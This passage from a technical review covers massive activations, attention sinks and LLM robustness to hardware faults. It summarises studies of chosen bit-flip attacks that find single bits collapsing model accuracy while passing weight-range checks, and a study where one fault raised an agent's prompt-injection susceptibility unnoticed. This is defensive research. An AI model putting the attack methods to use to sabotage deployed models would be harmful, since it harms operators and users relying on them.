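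The two 2026 studies agree closely on where the jump happens in some models. Both place it in layer 7 of Qwen3-8B and layer 4 of Qwen2.5-7B, although Sun and colleagues find that layer 5 also contributes in the latter. They agree less well with other work on Llama. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* gives layer 6 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 7 for its chat version, while Mao and colleagues find the source in layer 2 of a model that DeepSeek made from Llama-3.1-8B. The studies use different criteria, and in Llama-3.1 the values keep growing after they first appear, so the layer a study identifies depends partly on how large a value must be to count as massive.

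### How normalization makes different tokens alike

RMSNorm rescales a token with massive activations before the token enters a later attention block. In the earlier LLaMA2-7B example, values of 2,557 and −1,507 become about 55 and −32, and ordinary entries of about 0.2 shrink to about 0.004.

Suppose a second token has the same two massive activations but unrelated ordinary values. The cosine similarity of the two normalized vectors is 0.99998, so the next block receives practically the same input for both tokens. If the two massive activations disappear, the root mean square falls to 0.2, the ordinary entries return to about 1, and the cosine similarity drops to about zero.

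Zeroing the massive activations therefore replaces a vector that is the same in every text with one that depends on the text, which helps explain why doing so can make a model collapse. Sun and colleagues observed that in LLaMA2-7B, the vectors of tokens that later have massive activations point in different directions before the amplifying block and in almost the same direction after it.

Their keys become nearly constant too. A key is a weighted sum of the normalized entries, so in the example the two massive activations determine it almost completely. If the weights are similar in size, all 4,094 ordinary entries together contribute about 0.4 percent as much. Each head can therefore learn one fixed response to these tokens that works for any text.

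### Attention sinks and the implicit bias

In response, many heads give these tokens most of their attention, making them attention sinks. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao et al., 2024) shows how to process long streams of text by keeping the sink tokens in the model's working memory.

A sink forms in heads where the queries of ordinary tokens align better with the fixed key than with the keys of other tokens. Suppose the sink's score is 6 and each of 100 other tokens scores 0. Softmax gives the sink $e^6/(e^6+100)$, or about 80 percent of the attention. The same token doesn't become a sink in heads where queries align better with ordinary keys. Sun and colleagues base this explanation on the positions of queries and keys in trained models, so the evidence is correlational.

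The sink also affects what a head adds to the hidden state. If $C$ is the set of tokens with massive activations, the head's output for token $t$ splits into two parts:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \in C} a_{ti}\,v_i + \sum_{i \notin C} a_{ti}\,v_i$$

Here $a_{ti}$ is the attention from token $t$ to token $i$, and $v_i$ is token $i$'s value vector. The 2024 paper that named massive activations found that the first sum is almost the same for different tokens $t$, and called it an implicit attention bias. This sum acts like a constant that the head adds to every output, although the model has no separate parameter for it. Models that have such a parameter do not form massive activations.

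The constant comes from the value vectors, which are nearly fixed for the same reason as the keys. When Chen and colleagues replaced the keys and values of these tokens with averages from other texts, predictions barely got worse, which fits this explanation. Their experiment is the causal part of the evidence because it changed the vectors and measured the effect on predictions.

#### Why training might produce a place for unused attention

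Softmax weights always sum to one, so a head has to distribute its attention even when no earlier token is useful. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) explain in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that the surplus attention collects at a token with little content, typically the first.

The sink also lets a head adjust how much it contributes at each token, because the sink's share of the attention depends on the current query. If the sink takes 90 percent of the attention, the text-specific part of the output gets only 10 percent of the weight, compared with 80 percent when the sink takes 20 percent.

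Induction heads, for example, use the sink when they have nothing to copy. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to whatever came after it, which is useful only if the token has occurred before. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, found that three such heads in GPT-2 gave the first token between 79 and 97 percent of their attention on ordinary text. In texts where a random sequence appeared twice, induction heads instead gave 84 to 93 percent of their attention to the matching place.

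A second possible benefit is stability. Every attention block mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens could become too similar. A head that attends mostly to a constant mixes less. McClendon and colleagues cite earlier work that explains sinks this way. Li reports a related pattern, in which heads amplify differences between tokens significantly less than random rearrangements of the same attention weights do. This was true of 86 percent of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.7 percent of those in Llama-3-8B. The comparison shows that trained attention has this property, but not that training produced sinks because of it.

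Sun and colleagues favour the volume-control explanation and have causal evidence for it from training. When they gave every head an explicit gate that depended on the current token, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46 to 6.4 percent, with perplexity unchanged at 10.1. A gate that was the same for every input left 41.3 percent of heads with a sink. Because the fixed gate did not replace the sinks, they evidently supplied a control that responds to the text.

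### Sinks without massive activations

The chain described so far suggests that massive activations cause attention sinks. Sun and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, and changing one part of the design at a time. Their sink ratio is the share of heads with a sink, meaning that one token in the first half of a text receives more than 30 percent of the head's attention on average.

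| Change to the standard design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra RMSNorm after each block, input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| RMSNorm replaced by a bounded function applied to each entry separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Feed-forward blocks made linear | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
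| Feed-forward blocks replaced by attention blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Training only on predictions from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Changing the normalization almost eliminated massive activations but not attention sinks. With normalized queries and keys, the largest activation was 92, below the usual threshold of 100, yet 42 percent of heads still had a sink. The model that replaced RMSNorm with a bounded function had more sinks than the standard one. In RMSNorm, one large entry shrinks all the others, which can't happen with the bounded function because it treats each entry separately. The heads with sinks must have learned to recognise the first token in some other way.

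Massive activations can also form without the quadratic amplifier. Models with linear feed-forward blocks, or no feed-forward blocks, still developed activations above 600, but gradually over many layers. The amplifier is therefore an efficient way to produce massive activations, but not their underlying cause.

Sinks also became rarer while massive activations grew. In the model trained only on predictions from position 1,024 onwards, the largest activation was ten times the standard one, but only 13 percent of heads had a sink. Sun and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby text by letting them ignore distant tokens. However, they computed every sink ratio on texts of 64 tokens. The model was never trained to make predictions that early in a text, so its attention there may not be typical.

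These are the strongest causal results on how sinks and massive activations are related, although Sun and colleagues report only one figure per design and the variation between training runs is unknown. They count against the claim in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that massive activations cause sinks, at least as a general rule. That paper's main evidence is that sinks appear clearly in Qwen3-4B one layer after the massive activations. But it also reports some concentration of attention in the layer where the massive activations appear. That layer's attention block runs before the feed-forward block that creates them, so part of the sink comes first even in this model.

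### Removing massive activations from finished models

New models can evidently have attention sinks without massive activations. But a chip usually runs a model that is already trained, and that model's attention heads may depend on the massive activations that formed during training. Three studies tested this dependence by changing values in trained models.

Mao and colleagues overwrote channel 894 of the first token in LLaMA-3.2-1B, just before the block that creates the massive activations, and measured attention in the next layer. Across ten sentences, the first token normally received 89 percent of the attention. When they set the channel to −7.5 or lower, the massive activations disappeared and this share fell to about 46 percent. Some of that 46 percent may not be a sink, because every other token can attend to the first one, and in a ten-token sentence perfectly even attention would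 already give it 29 percent.

The same experiment also suggests that this channel does not control the sink alone. Changing its value from the normal 8.8 to zero, or even to −2.5, left the first token's share of attention near 89 percent. The sink disappeared only when the channel was set to a strongly negative value. Other channels must therefore be able to maintain the sink when this one is zero.

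Li intervened more broadly and held the three largest dimensions at zero or at their median after every layer. The effect on attention to the first token depended on the model:

| Model | Attention to the first token, normal | With three dimensions held |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 67.5% | 4.9% |
| GPT-2 | 54.7% | 55.0% |
| Pythia-410m | 64.0% | 71.3% |

The massive dimensions clearly support the attention sink in Llama-3-8B, but the sink survives without them in GPT-2 and Pythia. The intervention tests causation in all three models, and it shows that the link is missing in the latter two rather than reversed. Li attributes the difference to architecture, because Llama uses RMSNorm while GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm. But the models also differ in size, training data and position encoding, so testing three models on eight texts cannot isolate the cause.

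The Llama result may also be less specific than it seems. Li calls the effect surgical because attention to the current and previous tokens hardly changed, at about 4 percent each. But in texts of 128 tokens, the length used in the study, even attention would give the first and current tokens about 4.2 percent each on average. The entropy of the attention weights, which measures how evenly they are spread, rose from 1.37 to 3.84, close to the maximum of about 3.88 for such texts. The intervention seems to have made attention in Llama-3-8B almost uniform, so that the heads lost the ability to select any token as well as the sink.

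All three models became much worse at predicting text, with perplexity rising from between 25 and 45 to between about 4,000 and 1.3 million, while holding three random dimensions had little effect. GPT-2 and Pythia must therefore need these dimensions for something other than the sink. This result is hard to reconcile with Li's suggestion that models with LayerNorm have no comparably fragile channel.

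GPT-2 had seemed robust when Owen and colleagues zeroed its massive activations only once. Later layers may be able to restore a value that is deleted once, but not one that is deleted again after every layer. The comparison is inexact because Li also changed the three dimensions for all tokens, not just those with massive activations. Still, the results suggest that a brief error and a repeated one in the same dimension can have very different effects.

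*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports an experiment that removed entries only from the first token's input to attention, in a version of Qwen3-4B adapted to follow instructions. Removing the largest entries brought accuracy close to the level of guessing on two benchmarks. It fell from 80.3 to 49.2 percent on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, and from 86.7 to 29.1 percent on ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions.

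When the researchers instead removed up to 70 percent of the entries, choosing those with the largest RMSNorm gains, average accuracy over five tests rose slightly, from 64.4 to between 64.6 and 64.9 percent. This method probably spared the massive activations, because removing them should have done about as much damage as removing the largest entries did. The first token can evidently lose most of its vector as long as the few large entries remain. Together with the training experiments, this suggests that massive activations are one possible way to build an attention sink, and that some models cannot switch to another after training.

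### How massive activations grow during training

Massive activations emerge gradually during training, and which dimensions carry them depends on chance. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed in their random starting point. The three dimensions with the largest activations at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third.

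Within a run, the dimensions with the largest activations become fixed early. In one Pythia-410m run of 143,000 steps, the final top three were already the three largest after about 4,000 steps. In a smaller, 51-million-parameter model, the leading dimension changed twice before settling at about 5,000 steps, and the top three were then the same in ten unrelated texts. Someone who knows only a model's architecture therefore cannot predict which dimension will matter, although it remains stable once training has fixed it.

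#### Why large values help during training

One explanation for the growth concerns gradients, the signals that tell the optimizer how to change each weight. A sink token receives attention from many later tokens, so the gradients of all those tokens accumulate there. The gradient through RMSNorm becomes smaller as the token's root mean square grows. If $g_y$ is the gradient at the output of the normalization, $g_x$ the gradient at its input and $\gamma$ the vector of learned gains, then

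$$\|g_x\| \le \frac{\|\gamma\|_\infty\,\|g_y\|}{\text{rms}(x)}$$

where $\|\gamma\|_\infty$ is the largest gain in magnitude. Raising the root mean square from 1 to 46 lowers this limit by a factor of 46. The next block's input has the same overall size in both cases, so the token can grow a great deal without disturbing the forward computation much.

McClendon and colleagues tested the relationship in their small model by zeroing large channels one at a time. The gradient multiplied by the root mean square stayed almost constant, between 0.89 and 0.95, whichever channel they zeroed. This is causal evidence that the token's total size controls the gradient and that no single dimension has a special role. But zeroing the largest channel changed the root mean square by only about 5 percent, so no channel in this model was as dominant as the two largest values in LLaMA2-7B. The result may also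 not apply to Pythia-410m, where the leading group of channels was about 17 times larger than the next channel by the end of training.

Earlier work that McClendon and colleagues discuss tested the explanation more directly by reducing the gradient that flowed back through the value vectors during training. Massive activations became smaller but the sinks remained, which agrees with the experiments on normalization.

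#### Why they stop growing

Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, limits the growth. McClendon and colleagues took a model near its peak and continued training it with and without the penalty. The median size of all activations kept rising without the penalty, but with it fell by 11 percent at a constant learning rate and by 18 percent when the learning rate also declined. The comparison shows that weight decay reduces the general scale of the activations. Its effect on the massive activation itself is less clear, because that activation levelled off at a constant learning rate instead of falling.

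In a further experiment, stronger weight decay made the massive activation peak earlier and at a lower value. The peak value scaled roughly with $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is now the strength of the decay, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak. Consistent with this, removing weight decay from the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun and colleagues raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275. The sink ratio fell from 46.0 to 33.8 percent, so larger massive activations did not bring more sinks.

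With 200 billion training tokens instead of 100 billion, the largest activation was only 1,848, but the sink ratio rose to 63.3 percent. Once a massive activation dominates its token's vector, further growth barely changes the output of RMSNorm.

The optimizer helps explain why weight decay does not shrink the large channels. In Pythia, the raw gradients that maintain these channels amount to a growth rate of about 0.0001, far below the decay coefficient of 0.01. But AdamW divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size, which greatly enlarges a small but persistent gradient, and the maintaining force then exceeds the decay. This evidence is correlational, but it fits the earlier finding that replacing AdamW with SOAP greatly reduced outlier features. It does not explain which large channels survive, because the maintaining force was similar in channels that later collapsed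 and channels that lasted.

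## Random hardware faults and how far redundancy protects

Most of the experiments so far changed values that researchers chose for being unusually large. A random hardware fault can hit any value, and nearly always hits one of the billions of ordinary ones. The harm it does therefore depends on redundancy, meaning that many of a model's values can be wrong at once without visibly harming its output.

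Redundancy describes the typical error. If a model has $n$ bits and flipping bit $b$ does harm $D_b$, then

$$\text{average harm} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n} D_b \qquad\qquad \text{worst harm} = \max_b D_b$$

A model has average-case robustness if the average accuracy loss from a single bit flip is small, and worst-case robustness if the largest loss is small. Suppose a model has a million bits, and flipping one of them lowers accuracy by 50 points while flipping any other has no effect. The average loss is then only 0.00005 points. Spare parameters reduce the average loss but don't limit the largest one.

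### Random flips in OPT-125M

In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) stored the weights of OPT-125M, the smallest model in Meta's OPT series, as 8-bit integers and flipped each bit of its weight matrices with a probability of 3 in 10,000. They ran 500 trials with different random flips. The model's perplexity, normally about 25, stayed close to normal in most trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them (5.2 percent) and reached 6,442 in the worst one.

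The number of flips per trial can be calculated from the model's size. OPT-125M has 12 layers, each with four attention matrices of 768 × 768 weights and two feed-forward matrices of 768 × 3,072. These hold 84.9 million weights, or 680 million bits, so an average of about 204,000 bits flipped per trial, leaving roughly one weight in 420 wrong. The same calculation gives 15.5 million flips for LLaMA2-7B, which matches the count Liu and Chen report.

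A model that usually works with 204,000 flipped bits has a great deal of redundancy. But about one trial in 20 failed with that many flips, so redundancy gives no guarantee. If a single flip caused each failure, about one random flip in 4 million would ruin the model on its own.

Liu and Chen ran 1,000 trials at the same error rate on each of four larger models:

| Model | Flipped bits per trial | Trials with perplexity above 100 | Highest perplexity |
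|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 204,000 | 26 of 500 | 6,442 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 859,000 | 2 of 1,000 | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 of 1,000 | 153 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 of 1,000 | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 of 1,000 | 32,500 |

The two largest models had almost the same number of flips, but Qwen2.5-7B failed 34 times and LLaMA2-7B once. Size evidently doesn't determine how often a model collapses. The rates for the three models in the middle are uncertain because they rest on one or two failures each. OPT-125M also reaches the perplexity threshold of 100 more easily, because its perplexity only has to quadruple, while LLaMA2-7B's has to rise 19-fold.

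### Why the damaging bits feed channel 706

Liu and Chen then replayed individual bit flips from representative failed trials. Some flips reproduced the collapse on their own, which makes those bits single points of failure. Every such bit they traced was in a weight that multiplies channel 706, an input to a feed-forward matrix near the start of the model. Channel 706 reaches a magnitude of about 6 there, while the channels around it mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2.

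Each output is a dot product, so an error in one weight changes only one of the products. If the weight that connects channel $j$ to output $k$ changes by $\Delta W_{jk}$, the output for token $i$ changes by

$$\Delta y_{ik} = x_{ij}\,\Delta W_{jk}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the value of channel $j$ for that token.

The same weight error therefore does 30 times as much damage to the output at an activation of 6 as at 0.2.

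In a weight stored as an 8-bit integer, a bit flip does damage only if it hits a high bit and the weight multiplies a large activation. Flipping the highest bit changes the integer by 128, which is about as much as the largest weight in the group that shares a scale. If that largest weight is 0.25, the flip changes the weight by about 0.25. The output is then wrong by about 1.5 if the activation is 6, but only by about 0.05 if it is 0.2. Flipping the lowest bit changes the weight by about 0.002, so the output error is only about 0.012 even if the activation is 6.

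The formula holds for one matrix multiplication but, as Liu and Chen state, does not bound the error of the whole model. Later layers can shrink or increase the error.

It also cannot fully explain which flips ruin the model. Channel 706 feeds 3,072 weights in that matrix. At 3 flips per 10,000 bits, about 60 percent of the trials should have flipped the highest bit of at least one of these weights, yet the model collapsed in only 5.2 percent. Most such flips must therefore do limited damage, so the damage must also depend on which output the flipped weight feeds.

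Evidence from other models supports the link with large activations. Liu and Chen examined one single point of failure in each of LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and both were in weights attached to the input channel with the highest peak activation in its matrix. They also tested a defence that rotates the vectors to spread out the dominant channels, which leaves the matrix product unchanged in exact arithmetic. With this defence, none of the trials on the four larger models failed, which is causal evidence that concentrating large activations in a few channels contributes to the collapses.

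It is less clear which kind of large activation is responsible. Liu and Chen rank channels by their largest value at any token, so a channel could rank high because its values are large at most tokens, like an outlier feature, or because it has a massive activation at a single token.

### Faults in the computation

An arithmetic trojan resembles faults in the computation more closely than it resembles wrong weights in memory. Three studies have simulated such computational faults in language models. In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) simulated accelerators that multiply 8-bit integers. Huang and colleagues, whose results on programming tasks appeared earlier, changed one 16-bit number per run. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered the registers that hold the inputs of individual instructions on a graphics chip.

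| Study | Models | Where the bits flipped | Most vulnerable component | Most harmful bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | OPT-1.3B, LLaMA2-7B | 32-bit results of matrix products | Attention output matrix and down projection | High bits |
| Huang and colleagues | Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B, Gemma-7B | One activation or weight | Down projection | Highest exponent bit |
| Chai and colleagues | GPT-2, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3, in two sizes each | Registers of GPU instructions | Final matrix that scores the vocabulary | Highest exponent bit |

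Xie and colleagues come closest to simulating a faulty MAC unit in their experiments, because they corrupt the finished running sum. They left out permanent defects because they considered these fairly easy to detect. That assumption would not hold for a trojan that acts only under rare conditions.

#### The size of the error

In 16-bit floating-point numbers, flips of the highest exponent bit seem to cause nearly all the harm. Huang and colleagues flipped bits at different positions in Phi-3.5-mini's activations while it processed the prompt. Flipping the highest exponent bit lowered accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, from 84.0 to 62.8 percent. A random flip hits that bit one time in 16. If flips at the other 15 positions did no harm, random flips would lower accuracy by about 1.3 points on average, and Huang and colleagues measured a loss of 1.29 points for random flips at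 this stage. The close match may be partly luck, because their scores for the other positions range from 80.5 to 92.9 percent, and the highest of these is well above the score without faults.

Chai and colleagues found the same pattern in 32-bit registers. Flips in the lower bits silently changed the output in fewer than 1 percent of runs. Flips in the highest exponent bit did so in 23.4 percent of runs for GPT-2 and 24.2 percent for Llama-3.2. In one case, a flip changed a value of about 0.2 to $6.8 \times 10^{37}$.

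Huang and colleagues rank number formats by how well models recover from a bit flip, with quantized integers best, followed by fp16, 32-bit floating point and bf16. They attribute the weakness of bf16 to its larger exponent. Flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 produces 32,768 in fp16 but about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ in bf16. The 32-bit format has an exponent of the same size as bf16, but a random flip is half as likely to hit its highest exponent bit because the number has twice as many bits.

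OPT-125M usually survived 204,000 flips, while a single random flip measurably lowered average accuracy in the models that Huang and colleagues tested. The number format helps explain the difference. In the 8-bit OPT-125M, no flip could change a weight by much more than the largest weight in its group, and redundancy can absorb many errors of limited size. But a single floating-point error can be so large that it outweighs everything else in the sum.

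Xie and colleagues observed a related limit in matrices whose results the program converts back to 8 bits, such as the one that produces the keys. Flipping higher bits increased the damage only up to a point, because the conversion caps values at the largest that 8 bits can represent.

#### Which components are vulnerable

The down projection stands out in two of the studies. Huang and colleagues injected faults into the last layer on BoolQ as the model produced the first word of its answer. Faults in the output of the down projection lowered accuracy from 84.0 to 76.8 percent in Phi-3.5-mini, from 82.1 to 72.1 percent in DeepSeek-7B and from 85.0 to 74.6 percent in Gemma-7B. The gate and up projections were the most resilient parts of the layer.

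Xie and colleagues measured sensitivity partly through the operating voltage of a simulated chip. Lower voltages save energy but cause more errors, which the system must correct by repeating calculations. With their checksum method, the best voltage for the matrix that produces the value vectors in OPT-1.3B was 0.65 volts. The attention output matrix and OPT's equivalent of the down projection tolerated far fewer errors, and their best voltages were 0.82 and 0.83 volts, close to the normal 0.9.

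Xie and colleagues attribute this pattern to new outliers that the faults create, not to faults hitting existing outliers. The results of both matrices go into the hidden state, which is then normalized. A very large error becomes an outlier there and distorts the statistics that normalization uses for every entry. For example, if a hidden state has 4,096 entries with a root mean square of 0.3 and a fault changes one of them to 1,000, RMSNorm makes all the others about 52 times smaller than they would have been. An ordinary token then looks much like one with a massive activation.

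The same error would have less effect on normalization at a token that already has massive activations. If those activations are 2,557 and −1,507, a third value of 1,000 would raise the divisor only from 46 to 49, although the error would still add a large entry of about 20 to the normalized output. Xie and colleagues did not compare tokens with and without massive activations.

Huang and colleagues explain the weakness of the down projection differently. They argue that it concentrates an error because it narrows the vector, whereas a matrix that widens the vector spreads the error out. But in their experiments on computation faults, the flip occurs in the matrix's output, after the narrowing. The explanation based on normalization fits these experiments better, since the wrong number goes straight into the hidden state. Huang and colleagues did not analyse outliers, so their data cannot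 confirm this explanation.

Chai and colleagues also offer no outlier analysis, and their ranking looks different. They measured how often a visible deviation in a component's output led to a wrong answer. This happened in more than 18 percent of cases for the final matrix in Qwen3-0.6B, in about 3 to 6 percent for attention and feed-forward blocks, and in less than 2 percent for LayerNorm. The final matrix is vulnerable because its output is the list of scores from which the program picks the next token.

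The low figure for LayerNorm is consistent with Xie and colleagues' finding that errors entering normalization are dangerous, because Chai and colleagues counted errors that first appeared in the normalization output. By then the divisor may already have been computed correctly, and the fault may have changed just one entry by a small amount.

The studies disagree about which layers are most vulnerable to faults. Xie and colleagues found the early layers somewhat more vulnerable. Huang and colleagues found the last three more vulnerable in Phi-3.5-mini, which scored about 80.3 percent on a set of science questions with faults in those layers and 81.3 to 82.2 percent with faults in the first 29. The difference may come from when the errors were injected. Xie and colleagues injected them while the model processed the whole prompt, so an error in an early layer could spread to many tokens. Huang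 and colleagues injected them at the last prompt token, where later layers can still correct an error from an early layer but not one from a late layer.

#### A few large errors or many small ones

Xie and colleagues also compared a few large errors with many small ones in OPT-1.3B. They kept the total error the same and divided it into different numbers of equal parts. The attention output matrix failed after a few large errors but worked acceptably when the same total was spread over many small ones.

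The matrix that produces the keys behaved differently. It tolerated both a few large errors and many small ones, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors did severe damage. This may be because the conversion to 8 bits cuts off the largest errors but lets medium-sized ones through.

These results suggest that a chip would have to make fairly large errors to break the most sensitive matrices. But the results come from one model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the errors fell at random places. Small errors that always fall in the same dimension, or always have the same sign, could add up, and the experiment did not test this.

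#### Several faults at once

Chai and colleagues ran each of their six models 4,000 times with between one and eight faults. A single fault crashed the program or changed at least one token in 21.7 percent of runs on average, and eight faults did so in 85.6 percent. If each fault independently had a 21.7 percent chance of doing this, the probability for eight faults would be $1 - 0.783^8$, or 85.9 percent. The faults therefore seem to act independently, with no sign in this range that the first few use up redundancy that would protect against later ones.

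The 21.7 percent figure is a poor estimate of what faulty multiplication would do, because it includes crashes. Most of the crashes came from corrupted memory addresses and similar errors, which a defect confined to the MAC units would not produce. The instructions that calculate addresses were among the most vulnerable, while those that multiply matrices were fairly resilient.

Larger models weren't consistently more reliable. The larger model in each family had a lower overall failure rate, but when Chai and colleagues compared the two sizes on each of six tasks, the larger one was more reliable in only 7 of 18 cases. They used only one question or passage per task, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

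### Faults that persist

A fault can affect a language model's output long after it occurs, because the model stores the keys and values of each token and reuses them for every later one. This explains why Xie and colleagues found that errors during the processing of the prompt did more harm than errors during the writing of the answer. When Huang and colleagues flipped bits directly in these stored keys and values, accuracy on the science questions fell by less than one point on average, but the effect varied between layers. In Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy was 82.5 percent with faults in layer 8 and 73.3 percent with faults in layer 9.

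The mixture-of-experts design adds some redundancy, since a wrong weight does no harm while its expert is idle. On the same questions, a flipped weight during prompt processing lowered the score of the ordinary Phi-3.5-mini by 1.4 points, but that of the mixture-of-experts version by only 0.7. The advantage disappeared for faults in the computation, with drops of 1.1 points for the ordinary model and 1.3 for the mixture-of-experts version, because those faults occur in calculations that the model is using.

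These computation faults each occur once, but a chip defect can cause errors repeatedly. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) studied permanent and intermittent GPU defects in 7,664 training runs. The models tolerated rare faults, but moderately frequent faults in certain circuits and number formats could make training fail completely. The results don't apply directly to a finished model, because errors during training also change the weights. They suggest, however, that the location of a lasting defect matters as much as how often it causes errors.

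### Agents that act on faulty outputs

*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) reports that random bit flips can also trigger hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements rather than gibberish. These errors matter more when a model works as an agent, carrying out tasks by calling other programs and responding to the results.

In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) compared 6,814 normal and faulty runs of three models with 27 to 30 billion parameters. In each faulty run, they flipped two random bits in one random weight and left the error in place until the task ended.

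Agents that made a malformed call to another program still completed between 3 and 26 percent of the tasks, depending on the model, because they could detect the failure and retry. They never recovered from what Rubey and colleagues call a token storm, in which the model repeats one token until it reaches the length limit. Token storms occurred in 11.3 percent of faulty runs with Qwen3.6-27B and 1.3 percent with Qwen3.8-27B.

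A rate of 11.3 percent is high for a fault in one weight out of 27 billion. The number format may explain part of it. If each weight has 16 bits, two random flips hit its highest exponent bit in one run out of eight. The much lower rate in Qwen3.8-27B shows that other factors matter too.

The faults also made the agents more expensive to run. Across the three benchmarks, Qwen3.6-27B's average text output rose by 38 percent, and runs with token storms accounted for 96 percent of the increase. On HomeBench, a set of smart-home tasks, output grew by 51 percent, while accuracy fell only from 75.6 to 71.4 percent. In some faulty runs the damage wasn't obvious, because the agent wrote normally and made a valid call, but with a wrong number or an unjustified change to a transaction.

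Rubey and colleagues also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Random faults changed the attackers' success rate by at most 1.6 percentage points on average. The researchers then took one fault that had already led to a successful attack and ran Qwen3.6-27B with it on the whole benchmark. The attackers' success rate rose from 31 to 43 percent overall, and from 57 to 92 percent on tasks involving the messaging service Slack. The agent's score on its ordinary tasks did not fall, so a routine performance check would probably have missed the fault.

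## Chosen bit flips: how many single points of failure there are

An attacker with a copy of a model can search for its most damaging bits instead of waiting for a random fault to hit one. Several research groups have run such searches on language models, and their results help answer whether super weights are the only fragile points. Yu and colleagues listed at most six super weights in any model. If those were the only weak points, protecting them would be fairly easy, but a model with hundreds of critical bits would be harder to guard. Most of these experiments change the bits in software, so they measure what a flip would do, not how easily someone could cause it.

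### One flip in seven models

Early attacks needed several flips. *BitFlipScope* (2025) cites GenBFA, a method that lowered the accuracy of an 8-bit LLaMA3-8B-Instruct from 67.3 percent to zero with three flips. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) usually needed only one. They tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on MMLU, which has four options per question, and on SST-2, which asks whether a text is positive or negative. They counted a bit as critical if flipping it alone pushed accuracy below random guessing. The table gives the number of critical bits they found, first for MMLU and then for SST-2.

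| Model | bf16 | 8-bit, integer weights only | 8-bit, all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53 / 62 | 2 / 31 | 62 / 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15 / 15 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 / 8 | 2 / 1 | 8 / 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 / 30 | 2 / 1 | 4 / 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52 / 59 | 2 / 9 | 4 / 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 22 / 6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 / 37 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 6 |

In bf16, the worst single flip lowered accuracy to zero in all 14 combinations of model and test. The 8-bit versions keep some small groups of parameters, such as normalization gains, in 16-bit format. When the researchers flipped bits only in the integer weights, one flip was enough in 11 of the 14 combinations, and the other three took three to seven. When they could also change the 16-bit parameters, one flip was enough every time.

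No single flip in Gemma-3-12B's integer weights pushed it below chance. When the 16-bit parameters were included, 22 individual flips did so on MMLU, the same number as in the bf16 model. Its critical bits therefore seem to be mostly outside the large matrices. A normalization gain multiplies one dimension for every token, so an error in one gain affects the whole text.

Guo and colleagues allowed only flips that kept a weight within the range of the other weights in its layer, so a check for unusually large weights would miss all of them. In the experiments on random faults, by contrast, most of the harm came from exponent-bit flips that turned ordinary numbers into enormous ones.

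An accuracy of zero suggests that the model could no longer produce a valid answer, because a model that had lost all its knowledge but still picked an option would get about a quarter of the MMLU questions right. The researchers required the output to match the reference answer exactly, so gibberish scores zero. They also tested flips chosen on MMLU on other tasks. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 23 percent to zero in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 62 percent to zero in Qwen3-8B. On ARC-Easy, which normally doesn't require a model to write its answer, the two models still scored 32 and 41 percent, somewhat above chance. The damaged models had evidently kept a little of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, although they could no longer write an answer.

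Each test had only 100 questions, and the paper reports the best of three runs. That is still enough to show collapse, since a score of zero out of 100 makes a true accuracy above about 3 percent unlikely. The counts of critical bits are less certain, because a model with a true MMLU accuracy of 30 percent would score below 25 in about one sample out of nine. Some of the bits labeled critical in the table may therefore be less harmful than that label implies.

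### How many critical bits a model has

The counts are also lower bounds, because Guo and colleagues tested only 100 candidate bits at a time, each in a different weight. Even so, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has more than 50 weights in which flipping one bit pushes the model's performance below chance. This is consistent with the short lists of super weights, because removing a weight only tests whether the model depends on it, while flipping a bit can also make a harmless weight harmful.

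The random-fault trials of Liu and Chen, in which each bit flipped with a probability $p$ of 0.0003, allow a separate estimate. Suppose a model has $N$ critical bits and every failed trial was caused by at least one of them. The failure rate is then

$$F = 1-(1-p)^N \quad\text{so}\quad N \approx \frac{-\ln(1-F)}{p}$$

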